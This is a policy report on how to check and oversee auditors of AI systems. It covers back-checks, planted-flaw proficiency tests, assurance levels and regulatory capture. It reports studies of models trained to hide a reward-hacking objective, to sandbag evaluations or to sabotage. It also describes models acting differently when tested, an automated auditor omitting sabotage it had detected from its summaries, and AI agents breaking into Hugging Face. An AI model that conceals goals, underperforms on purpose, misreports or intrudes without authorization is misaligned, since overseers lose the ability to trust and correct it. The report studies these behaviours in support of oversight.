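Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a back-check will rarely match the first audit exactly. Reyes reported proper responses in 490 of 500 conversations, a failure rate of 2%. If that rate were correct, a back-check of 100 conversations would find two failures on average. It would find four or more by chance about 14% of the time, so four failures would be weak grounds for doubting the audit. Ten or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 back-checks.

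Even a large difference between the results of the original audit and the back-check can have an innocent explanation, such as a change to the chatbot in between. If both auditors used AI tools, the tools could also cause the difference. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the behavior an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context the auditor has. A fair back-check would therefore have to use the same context, questions and settings as the original audit.

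A second auditor who asks the same questions can check whether the first reported the answers honestly. But if the questions were too easy, both auditors will get the same reassuring result. New questions would test the quality of the audit better, although a different result would be harder to interpret.

When an audit depends on judgement, an oversight body could start by measuring how much good auditors agree. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking inter-rater reliability, the extent to which auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If five respected auditors review the same file and split three to two on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, it would be unfair to punish a sixth for siding with the two.

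### A model with a hidden objective

Two auditors can agree and both be wrong, so an examiner who wants to measure how often an auditor finds faults needs to test the auditor on a system whose faults the examiner already knows. Medical laboratories take proficiency tests like this, in which they analyse samples without knowing what the organiser put in them.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test for AI auditors. They trained a language model to pursue an objective, then trained it not to reveal that objective when questioned. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

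The experiment worked like a laboratory's proficiency test. The examiners knew the right answer and the teams did not, so nobody could defend a wrong answer as a difference of opinion. But one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up from July 2025, points out that people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer, and that expert auditors are too scarce for good statistics.

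Anthropic solved this by giving the test to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to study its internal workings. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck with an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and the system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and studying the model's internals were key to finding the objective, and many outside auditors can do neither. The scores may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this test while developing them.

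### Harder tests and false alarms

Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners set human auditors a harder test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five language models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they scored worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

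A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell the two sandbagging models from the three harmless ones and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a further 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it identified the sandbagging model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. The first team had set out to fool the second, so an ordinary audit might be easier. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their experiment was too small to estimate how often auditors would succeed.

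In a more successful test in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, sorted all five correctly within two hours, using transcripts and reports from an automated auditor. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected sabotage by the other two in individual conversations but omitted this from its overall summaries. Inspectors who read only an auditor's summary could therefore miss a serious fault.

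This was an easier test than the British one, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

AuditBench, published in February 2026, made it possible to test auditors on many more models. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator with ordinary chat tools identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. The scoring was more lenient than a client would be, because the investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, even if the other nine were wrong.

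False alarms can be very common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor had to describe a model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the model had no planted quirk, the auditor correctly said so in about half of its attempts under two sets of instructions to the model. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor was right in only 8% of its attempts.

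Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, found a similar problem in a medical setting. They built models that predict what will happen to stroke patients, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk to a particular group of patients, and mixed these with eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, using only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models.

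But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the check the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was present in the model but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. A proficiency test therefore has to specify how large a fault must be to count, and it also has to count false alarms.

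### What would a pass mark show?

Suppose an oversight body gives auditors a set of systems containing 20 planted flaws and requires them to find at least 16. If d is the chance that an auditor finds any one flaw, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(20 − k), for k = 16 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws out of 20. The formula adds up the chances of finding exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 flaws. An auditor who finds 90% of flaws in the long run passes about 96% of the time, and one who finds 60% passes about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds 75% passes about 41% of the time, so the result is largely luck.

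A shorter test is worse at telling good auditors from weak ones. With five flaws and a pass mark of four, the auditor who finds 90% of flaws still passes 92% of the time, but the one who finds 60% now passes 34% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, so that finding one makes an auditor no more or less likely to find another. Suppose instead that the 20 flaws come in four groups of five, and that an auditor finds all five flaws in a group if they know the right technique and none if they don't. An auditor then needs to find all four groups to pass, because three groups contain only 15 flaws. The strong auditor's chance of passing falls from 96% to 66%, and the weak one's rises from 5% to 13%. An examiner should therefore use many different kinds of flaw.

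To penalise false alarms, the examiner could add ten clean systems and fail anyone who accuses more than two of them. An auditor who wrongly accuses 5% of clean systems would meet this condition about 99% of the time. One with a 50% rate would meet it about 5% of the time.

The planted flaws must also resemble those in real systems, which is harder to ensure. In AuditBench, the investigator's average success rate was 51.3% on models trained in one way and 22.2% on models trained in another. An examiner could therefore make the same auditor look much better or worse by choosing how to plant the flaws. Nobody knows which method best imitates the flaws that arise by accident in commercial systems.

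Auditors may also learn which kinds of flaw the examiner tends to plant. Liu and Yang wrote a simple program to detect the three kinds in their experiment, and it found all 24 flaws. It might have missed a fourth kind. An oversight body would therefore have to continually invent new kinds of flaw and keep them secret.

The pass mark has to match what auditors can do. AuditBench's investigator achieved a success rate of 58% at best, and an auditor with that rate would pass the 20-flaw test less than 4% of the time. If human auditors did no better on flaws that difficult, a compulsory test would disqualify almost all of them.

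A good score shows what auditors can do when they know someone is marking their work. They may be less careful with an ordinary client, especially one who prefers a lenient report. A more realistic test would have a cooperative client submit a flawed system without telling the auditor it is a test, but this would require safeguards to keep the system away from real users.

### Looking back after an incident

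An incident can reveal a fault that an audit missed, which gives an oversight body a good reason to review the audit. But a fault looks obvious once it is known, so the fair test is whether a careful auditor with the same time and access would probably have found it.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers tried to reproduce the behaviour. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an AI auditor that invented scenarios for another model and simulated its surroundings. The auditor brought out the misbehaviour seen in each of the incident's four steps, although some steps took far more attempts than others.

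This suggests automated testing can find such behaviour if the auditor pays for enough attempts. But the researchers had told their auditor which behaviours to look for, and they tested a different company's model, GLM 5.2. The result is therefore only weak evidence that an auditor working before July should have predicted the break-in.

Investigators also need evidence from the time of the incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by how much the investigator can access. White-box access includes the model's internals and training data. Grey-box access covers records of the model's use, such as its instructions and the actions it took, and black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access unless the company cooperates. A law could require companies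 to preserve the other records and hand them over.

Incidents will never be enough by themselves, because many faults never cause one that anybody notices.

### What can an auditor conclude from limited access?

An auditor who misses a fault may not have had the access needed to find it. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to question a system freely. The answers are good evidence of how the system behaves, but they can't show whether its developer follows good practice.

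The number of test messages matters too. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 messages of a certain kind, an auditor who sends 300 such messages has a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. The auditor could truthfully report finding none, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot never gives them.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that limited access can cause false alarms as well as missed dangers, because evaluators have less context and less time to rerun a test with a surprising result.

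In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
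| 2: moderate | Months; some access to internals, decision records and staff in several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the auditor's sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs kept secret | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
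| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, only level 1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

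The levels would let an oversight body judge an auditor's claims without redoing the audit. An auditor who had three weeks and could only question one model has no basis for declaring a whole company safe, even if every test went well. But the levels don't measure how well an auditor uses the available time and access, and more access doesn't guarantee a better audit. In AuditBench, tools for examining a model's internals helped the investigator less than the best tools for questioning it.

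### Are standards too immature to enforce?

Opponents of regulation can reasonably object that nobody should punish auditors for breaking standards that experts have not yet settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (September 2026) noted that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and that experts agree little about the main risks. Verma and colleagues also found no standard tools or measures for AI audits.

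Some of the tests auditors might use contain mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five AI models to look for faults in BIXBench, a test of how well AI agents analyse biological data. Together the models found 83% of the faults the paper counted, one of which was an ambiguous instruction. An auditor who relied on such a question could mark a system down for a reasonable answer.

AI models may also behave differently during tests, as Taylor and colleagues note. An auditor might therefore run every test correctly and still get a misleading result. In January 2026, Anthropic updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make its scenarios more realistic and so harder for models to recognise as tests.

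These problems are a strong argument against fining auditors merely for missing a fault. The specialists in the sandbagging experiment spent 240 person-hours and still misclassified most of the models. An auditor who worked as carefully and made the same mistakes would not deserve a penalty. Requiring auditors to use particular technical methods could also discourage them from adopting better ones. British officials feared that certifying methods would have the same effect.

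An oversight body can regulate auditors' conduct before the technical methods are settled. Brundage and colleagues describe a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the client. It also covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication, and it prohibits payment that depends on the result.

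Even if experts disagree on how to detect sandbagging, an inspector can read the contract to see whether the auditor earned a bonus for a favourable result, and can compare the report with the auditor's records. Some of the worst failures in other industries didn't depend on a scientific dispute about the best method either. IBT made up the weights of rats, and TRUSTe allegedly skipped yearly checks it had promised.

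Conduct rules would not catch an auditor who is honest and independent but incompetent. They could also encourage auditors to perfect their paperwork while asking easy questions. Brundage and colleagues want a future oversight body to combine "durable goals" with "evolving practices". For example, a lasting rule might require auditors to have enough evidence for every conclusion, while frequently updated guidance would define what counts as enough for a particular kind of test.

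The body could then enforce technical rules one at a time, as each method became reliable, starting with simple calculations such as a hiring tool's impact ratio. For tests with planted flaws, it could publish auditors' scores for a few years before requiring auditors to pass. Meanwhile, clients could use the scores, and researchers could check whether high scorers also did better in back-checks of their ordinary audits.

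Someone would still have to decide when a method was reliable enough to enforce, and many of the people who know most about these methods work for AI developers or auditors.

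## Could the industry capture the oversight body?

An oversight body that hires its experts from the industry, and asks the industry which tests to enforce, may come to adopt the industry's views. A regulator is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. A rule can be worth millions to each of a few firms but cost each member of the public too little for them to fight it.

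Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on preventing capture, use the word only when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest. A decision that pleases an industry is not always a sign of capture, because a regulator may drop a rule after companies show that it doesn't work. Capture is hard to prove, since people disagree about what the public interest requires.

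A regulator may favor the companies it oversees if its budget depends on their goodwill or its staff hope to work for them. If it gets most of its information from the industry, it may hear only what suits the industry. Staff who trained and worked alongside the people they regulate may share their outlook even without a bribe or job offer. Companies can also persuade politicians to cut the regulator's budget or replace its leaders.

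The audit firms that an oversight body for AI auditors inspects could capture it, and so could the AI companies that hire those firms. Both would gain from lenient inspections. But audit firms would like the law to require more audits and make it hard for new firms to enter the market, while AI companies would usually prefer few audits and many firms competing to do them cheaply. That conflict gives each side a reason to complain when the body favors the other, but it offers no protection where both would benefit, such as in keeping inspection findings secret.

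### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The PCAOB waits until shortly before an inspection to tell an accounting firm which audits it will examine, so that the firm can't tidy up the files. In 2014 KPMG received about twice as many critical comments from inspectors as its competitors did, and it began recruiting PCAOB staff. One recruit, Brian Sweet, gave senior colleagues the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015.

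*Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how Cynthia Holder, who led inspections at the PCAOB, then gave Sweet information about pending inspections while seeking a job at KPMG. She kept working on KPMG inspections during that time, which broke PCAOB rules, and took more confidential material with her when she left to join the firm.

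In March 2016 Holder got that year's list from Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion. Sweet shared it with David Middendorf, whose department was responsible for the quality of KPMG's audits, and with others. They arranged a secret second review of the listed audits and gave the partners in charge a false explanation. The reviewers strengthened the paperwork and sometimes did audit work the original team had not done.

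Wada sent a preliminary list of the 2017 inspections with his CV, and later the final version, which he called "the grocery list". The scheme ended when a KPMG partner who had received early notice of an inspection reported it. Holder deleted messages, and Sweet burned evidence and gave KPMG's lawyers a falsified copy of the list.

KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating by KPMG's auditors on training exams, and the firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. A judge sentenced Holder to eight months in prison. Wada received nine months (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*) and Middendorf a year and a day (U.S. Attorney's Office,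 Southern District of New York, *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*).

Courts later overturned all of these convictions. Prosecutors had relied mainly on the law against wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain property. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that confidential information about a regulator's plans was not property under that law. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the government then conceded it had not proved the inspection lists were property either. In December 2023 the appeals court sent the cases of Middendorf and Wada back for dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that the trial judge threw out Holder's convictions in March 2024, after she had served her sentence. Sweet and two other former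 KPMG executives who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions overturned.

These rulings depended on the meaning of "property", not on whether the leak had happened. A law setting up an oversight body for AI auditors could avoid the problem by making it a specific offence to leak or misuse inspection plans.

The leak was a narrow form of capture. KPMG did not persuade the PCAOB to lower its standards, and it probably wouldn't have gone to so much trouble if it hadn't feared inspections. But someone inside KPMG exposed the leak, and otherwise the firm's inspection results might have kept improving because of the leaked information. An oversight body for AI auditors would hold equally tempting secrets, including which audits it planned to back-check and which flaws it had planted in test systems. If a list of planted flaws leaked, the test could become worthless for assessing any auditor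 who saw the list.

### Who pays for the FDA's drug reviews?

Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on reviewing drugs in the year to September 2025. That is 77%, compared with 78% the year before and 74% in 2021.

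The FDA charges drug companies when they submit an application, charges a yearly fee for each eligible approved drug, and pools the money, so no company is paying for a particular decision. A formula in the law sets the total the FDA aims to collect, so approving one more drug does little for its budget. The law also requires a minimum contribution from taxpayers. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million of taxpayers' money.

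The industry's leverage comes mainly from the need to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how quickly it will work and what the fees will pay for. Project On Government Oversight's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding* counted 70 such meetings, all closed to the public, between September 2015 and January 2016. The next agreement would run from 2028 to 2032, and Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that the draft took more than a year of negotiation with the industry and consultation with others. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, so the FDA has a strong interest in reaching a deal that companies will support in Congress. A memo by the AI Now Institute, based on a meeting of experts, warns that the FDA is also weaker because it has to account to the companies for its budget.

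Daniel Carpenter has led several studies of whether this arrangement changes the FDA's decisions. Under the early agreements, the FDA had to review nine in ten applications by a deadline, which was six months for drugs that filled an unmet need or greatly improved on existing treatments. Missing its targets could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines (*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). For the six-month drugs, the rate of approval among applications still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. There had been no such jump before the fees began.

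The study then followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, a prominent label about a serious danger. They had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

Safety withdrawals are rare, so even a sevenfold rise in the odds affects few drugs. Reviewers may also have left the hardest cases until last, although the analysis adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority. The FDA disputed an earlier version of the research, published in 2008. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, saying that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready". The researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them.

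Strictly, this is evidence against deadlines rather than fees. An agency funded entirely by taxpayers might also rush if Congress cut its budget whenever it missed a deadline. But here the companies that wanted quick decisions also paid for them and helped set the timetable.

Defenders of the FDA's industry fees argue that the money paid for more staff, which made reviews faster. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that each additional 100 FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The amount of funding appeared to matter much more than its source. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, while the median approval now takes 12 months, or eight for priority drugs. The Chamber,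 which represents businesses, credits the whole change to the fee programme, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that. Faster reviews also benefit patients waiting for useful drugs, so they do not necessarily show that the industry has captured the FDA.

Large drug companies get quicker approvals than small ones. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested whether favouritism explained this, using data on 766 drugs. They traced the advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with companies that had applied often, and to its preference for the first drugs to treat a disease. An oversight body would likewise get to know the largest AI audit firms best, so a newcomer could face more questions and a longer wait without anyone acting corruptly.

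### The same routes in AI

Experts in testing advanced AI already move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, later moved to Anthropic. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, whose proposals for auditing developers come up often in this debate, both used to work at OpenAI.

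These moves do not show that anyone's judgement was biased, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against bias. A ban on hiring from developers would also exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Research on other regulators is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skills. Tough enforcement may impress a law firm that wants a skilled litigator, but an AI auditor hiring a former inspector might prefer one who had caused it less trouble.

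Funding has caused problems too. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions for testing AI models. OpenAI could see most of the questions and answers, and its contract kept Epoch from revealing the funding until OpenAI announced a new model's score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote questions did not know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. The episode did not show that the score was wrong, but outsiders could not judge that risk while the arrangement was secret.

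An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer for access. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report because METR had seen confidential information. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, and it may have changed nothing important in the report. But an evaluator that publishes harsh findings has reason to worry that the developer will give it less access next time. An oversight body with no legal right to information would depend on developers in the same way, especially if it asked them to explain which faults an auditor could reasonably have found.

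Shared outlook is harder to document because it requires no improper act. A body staffed mainly by people from frontier laboratories might take great care over tests for biological weapons and little over hiring tools. That could happen without any pressure from industry. In 2025, for example, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This was a political choice about one institute's work, but an oversight body that relied on the institute for expertise would also lack expertise on bias.

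AI companies also have money to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national rules for AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic has funded an opposing group, so AI companies would not always push a regulator in the same direction.

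The large accounting firms have the longest record of influencing the rules for auditors. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, the SEC proposed to stop them from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited. Three of the five largest firms fought the plan, and members of Congress pressured the SEC. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, later said that those members had threatened the agency's funding. The SEC settled for a weaker rule that allowed much of the consulting but made companies disclose what they paid for it.

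In AI, the firms' interests are visible, but there is less evidence of improper influence. A 2025 joint paper by EY and the accountancy body ACCA urged policymakers to support consistent standards for AI assessments. The advice is sensible, though such standards would also suit a firm with offices in many countries. California's decision to judge accountants mainly by their own profession's rules also benefits them, even if lawmakers had good reasons to avoid duplicate regulation.

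Rules that apply to every auditor can still favour large firms. Suppose an oversight body's paperwork costs each auditor $200,000 a year. A firm that earns $500 million from AI audits would spend 0.04% of that on the paperwork, while a specialist firm earning $2 million would spend 10%. If large firms supply most of the people who write the rules, those people may not notice the burden on small firms, or may not mind it.

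### Which safeguards work?

A levy set by law, like the PCAOB's, stops companies from withholding money, but the FDA's experience suggests that the levy's terms matter more than who pays it. A levy that continued until Congress repealed it, and did not depend on targets agreed with the payers, would deny them much of the leverage that drug companies have over the FDA. Politicians could still cut the budget, as the PCAOB found in 2025. Charging AI companies as well as audit firms would spread the cost, but a few developers could still pay most of it, so a published formula should set what each one owes.

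Cooling-off periods limit the work officials can do after leaving a regulator. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars former PCAOB board members from practising before the board for a year and lets the board impose a similar ban on former staff, but neither ban stops an inspector from joining an audit firm. Holder's case also shows that a rule against inspecting a prospective employer is weak if nobody enforces it. A better rule would require inspectors to report any job talks with a firm and would immediately end their access to that firm's files and inspection plans. A one-year ban on joining a firm they had recently inspected would have blocked Holder's move. It would have done less about Wada, who was not responsible for KPMG inspections but could still obtain the firm's inspection list.

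Such bans may make scarce experts harder to recruit, because people may refuse a public job that limits their next one. An oversight body could respond by paying inspectors during the year they have to wait. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI evaluators, and research on patent examiners and SEC lawyers is mixed, which is a reason to start with a narrow ban rather than a long, industry-wide one.

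Publishing inspection results lets outsiders notice suspicious changes, but outsiders can't explain those changes while the inspectors' drafts stay secret, as with the Big Four's latest results. An AI oversight body could publish how many findings its inspectors proposed, how many its leaders dropped, and the general reasons, without identifying clients. It could also report results for randomly chosen audits separately, because changes in how it selects risky audits would not affect those results.

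If affected groups, such as job applicants and investors, have seats on the body, they can object to decisions that suit the industry. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reserves exactly two of the PCAOB's five seats for people who are or have been certified accountants, which keeps the profession from holding a majority. Protections that the law doesn't require are easier to remove. The PCAOB plans to close its investor advocate's office, which is a reason for an AI law to create any such office itself rather than leave that to the body.

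A seat does not guarantee good decisions either. Patient groups wanted the FDA's deadlines as much as drug companies did, and the 2012 study suggests that the deadlines left some patients worse off. To question a complicated test, groups also need money for technical advice, and that money should not come from the companies involved.

New York offers direct evidence that a second reviewer can help. Its Comptroller found potential problems in bias audits that the city's own department had missed. The Comptroller had no need to protect the department's reputation and could publish the results. The SEC also reviews the PCAOB's decisions, but it controls who sits on the board, so an industry that won over the SEC's leaders could influence the PCAOB too. The industry would gain less from winning over a reviewer that could inspect the oversight body and publish its findings but could not hire or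 fire the body's leaders.

The PCAOB's recent changes show how hard it is to recognise capture from outside. Large audit firms may welcome its plans to loosen quality control rules and narrow enforcement. But *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reported in November that the PCAOB has also set up five specialist enforcement units to strengthen its investigations. The cases those units bring against large firms over the next few years will be better evidence than either announcement of whether it has been captured.

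### Are auditors safer from capture without an oversight body?

Auditors can be captured whether or not anyone oversees them, since their clients choose and pay them. Hartmann and colleagues note a fear of "audit capture", in which companies use their market power against outside auditors. Without an oversight body, an AI company that wants a favourable report needs to influence only the auditor it hires. An oversight body adds the risk that someone will review the auditor's file.

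Even a partly captured oversight body could be better than none. In the earlier example, an auditor protects $2 million of future profit by being lenient, and raising the chance of detection from 2% to 25% cuts the penalty needed to deter this from $100 million to $8 million. If industry pressure halved the number of back-checks and the chance of detection fell to 12.5%, a penalty above $16 million would be enough.

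That calculation assumes the pressure weakens inspections equally for every firm. A firm that had obtained the inspection list, as KPMG did, could prepare the chosen files and be careless with the rest. Its chance of detection might return to close to 2% while its honest competitors still paid for full compliance. It could also advertise its good inspection results, which an unregulated auditor does not have.

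A captured body does the most harm when its approval is compulsory and courts give it a lot of weight. If it alone could license auditors, it could refuse a strict newcomer or threaten a critic's livelihood. An unregulated market has no single gatekeeper with that power. If courts treated an approved audit as proof that a developer had been careful, people injured by a bad system might lose their cases. California's lawmakers avoided this danger by dropping that kind of legal protection for developers from SB 813.

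Independent critics matter even when an oversight body exists. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors and insurers can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug after the FDA has approved it, which gives patients some protection when the agency was not rigorous enough. Researchers and journalists could provide a similar check on AI if the law let them test systems and publish their findings without the oversight body's permission.

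## Which body should oversee AI auditors, if any?

Researchers who want a body to oversee AI auditors disagree about how much power it should have and whether the government should run it. Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board in 2022. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a board that keeps guidance for auditors up to date. Brundage and colleagues want a body much like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments run the most sensitive tests themselves.

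| Proposal | Where the overseer would sit | Its power over auditors | Who would audit developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | A public agency or a separate public-interest institution | Sets standards and independence rules; disciplines auditors | Many kinds of outsider, including public-interest groups |
| Manheim and colleagues | An independent board with members from industry, government and the public | Issues guidance; might also accredit | Outside auditors, alongside companies' internal ones |
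| Brundage and colleagues | A non-profit whose standards need government approval | Accredits, inspects, fines and removes accreditation | Private firms and non-profits |
| Stein and colleagues | A government body, such as an AI safety institute | Reviews private auditors' work | The government for the most sensitive model tests; private auditors for most other work |

### What each design could achieve

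The board that Raji and colleagues describe could help auditors gain access to companies' data and systems, as well as punish them. Raji and colleagues regard the lack of such access as the greatest weakness of AI auditing, and suggest that the board might vet auditors before companies let them in. An auditor who lost the board's approval would then lose access too, a much harsher penalty than removal from a list that clients never consult.

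The board could also make auditors more consistent before punishing any of them. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent.

Manheim and colleagues worry most about rules going out of date. ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images within about a year, so they think an audit standard written for the first version would have been inadequate by the end of 2023. The board they propose would answer new questions as they came up, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accountants.

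They propose requiring auditors to report a dangerous fault even if the developer fixed it before release, a rule that would be valuable under any of these designs. Without it, a developer could submit a carelessly built system, let the auditor find the problems, fix only those and receive a clean report.

But guidance would not have stopped an auditor like BF Borgers, which the SEC accused of putting new dates on old audit workpapers. Manheim and colleagues leave companies, auditors and governments to decide whether the board should accredit auditors or only publish standards. They also accept that the board alone would not solve capture.

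Brundage and colleagues would give their proposed body the power to act against such an auditor. They prefer a non-profit to a government department partly because it could pay more, and it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Their precedents include FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and NERC, which sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. Both are private bodies that work under government supervision.

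They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the body. Auditors who work in many countries would benefit from one set of rules. Such a body would be hard to arrange, though, because a government may not want to rely on auditors whom a partly foreign board can remove.

The necessary laws could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on how many auditors there are and how good their work is. These reports could embarrass auditors who do poor work, but the people writing them could not demand an auditor's files, and some of the funders would be the auditors' clients.

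Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit systems, most of them American, and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm to outsiders was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, the government helps design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do the testing and the government checks only the auditors.

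Under this approach, a public body would run AI tests that need access to a model's internals or involve secrets such as how to make a biological weapon. Private auditors would handle most security and governance audits, along with simpler tests that only require asking the model questions. The comparison shows how governments divide the work, but it doesn't show which division works best because Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the nine systems were.

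A government that ran its own tests would understand the methods well enough to judge tests run by others. It would also need a large staff. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of people for auditing. Someone else would also have to check the government's tests, as the New York State Comptroller did with the city's reviews of bias audits.

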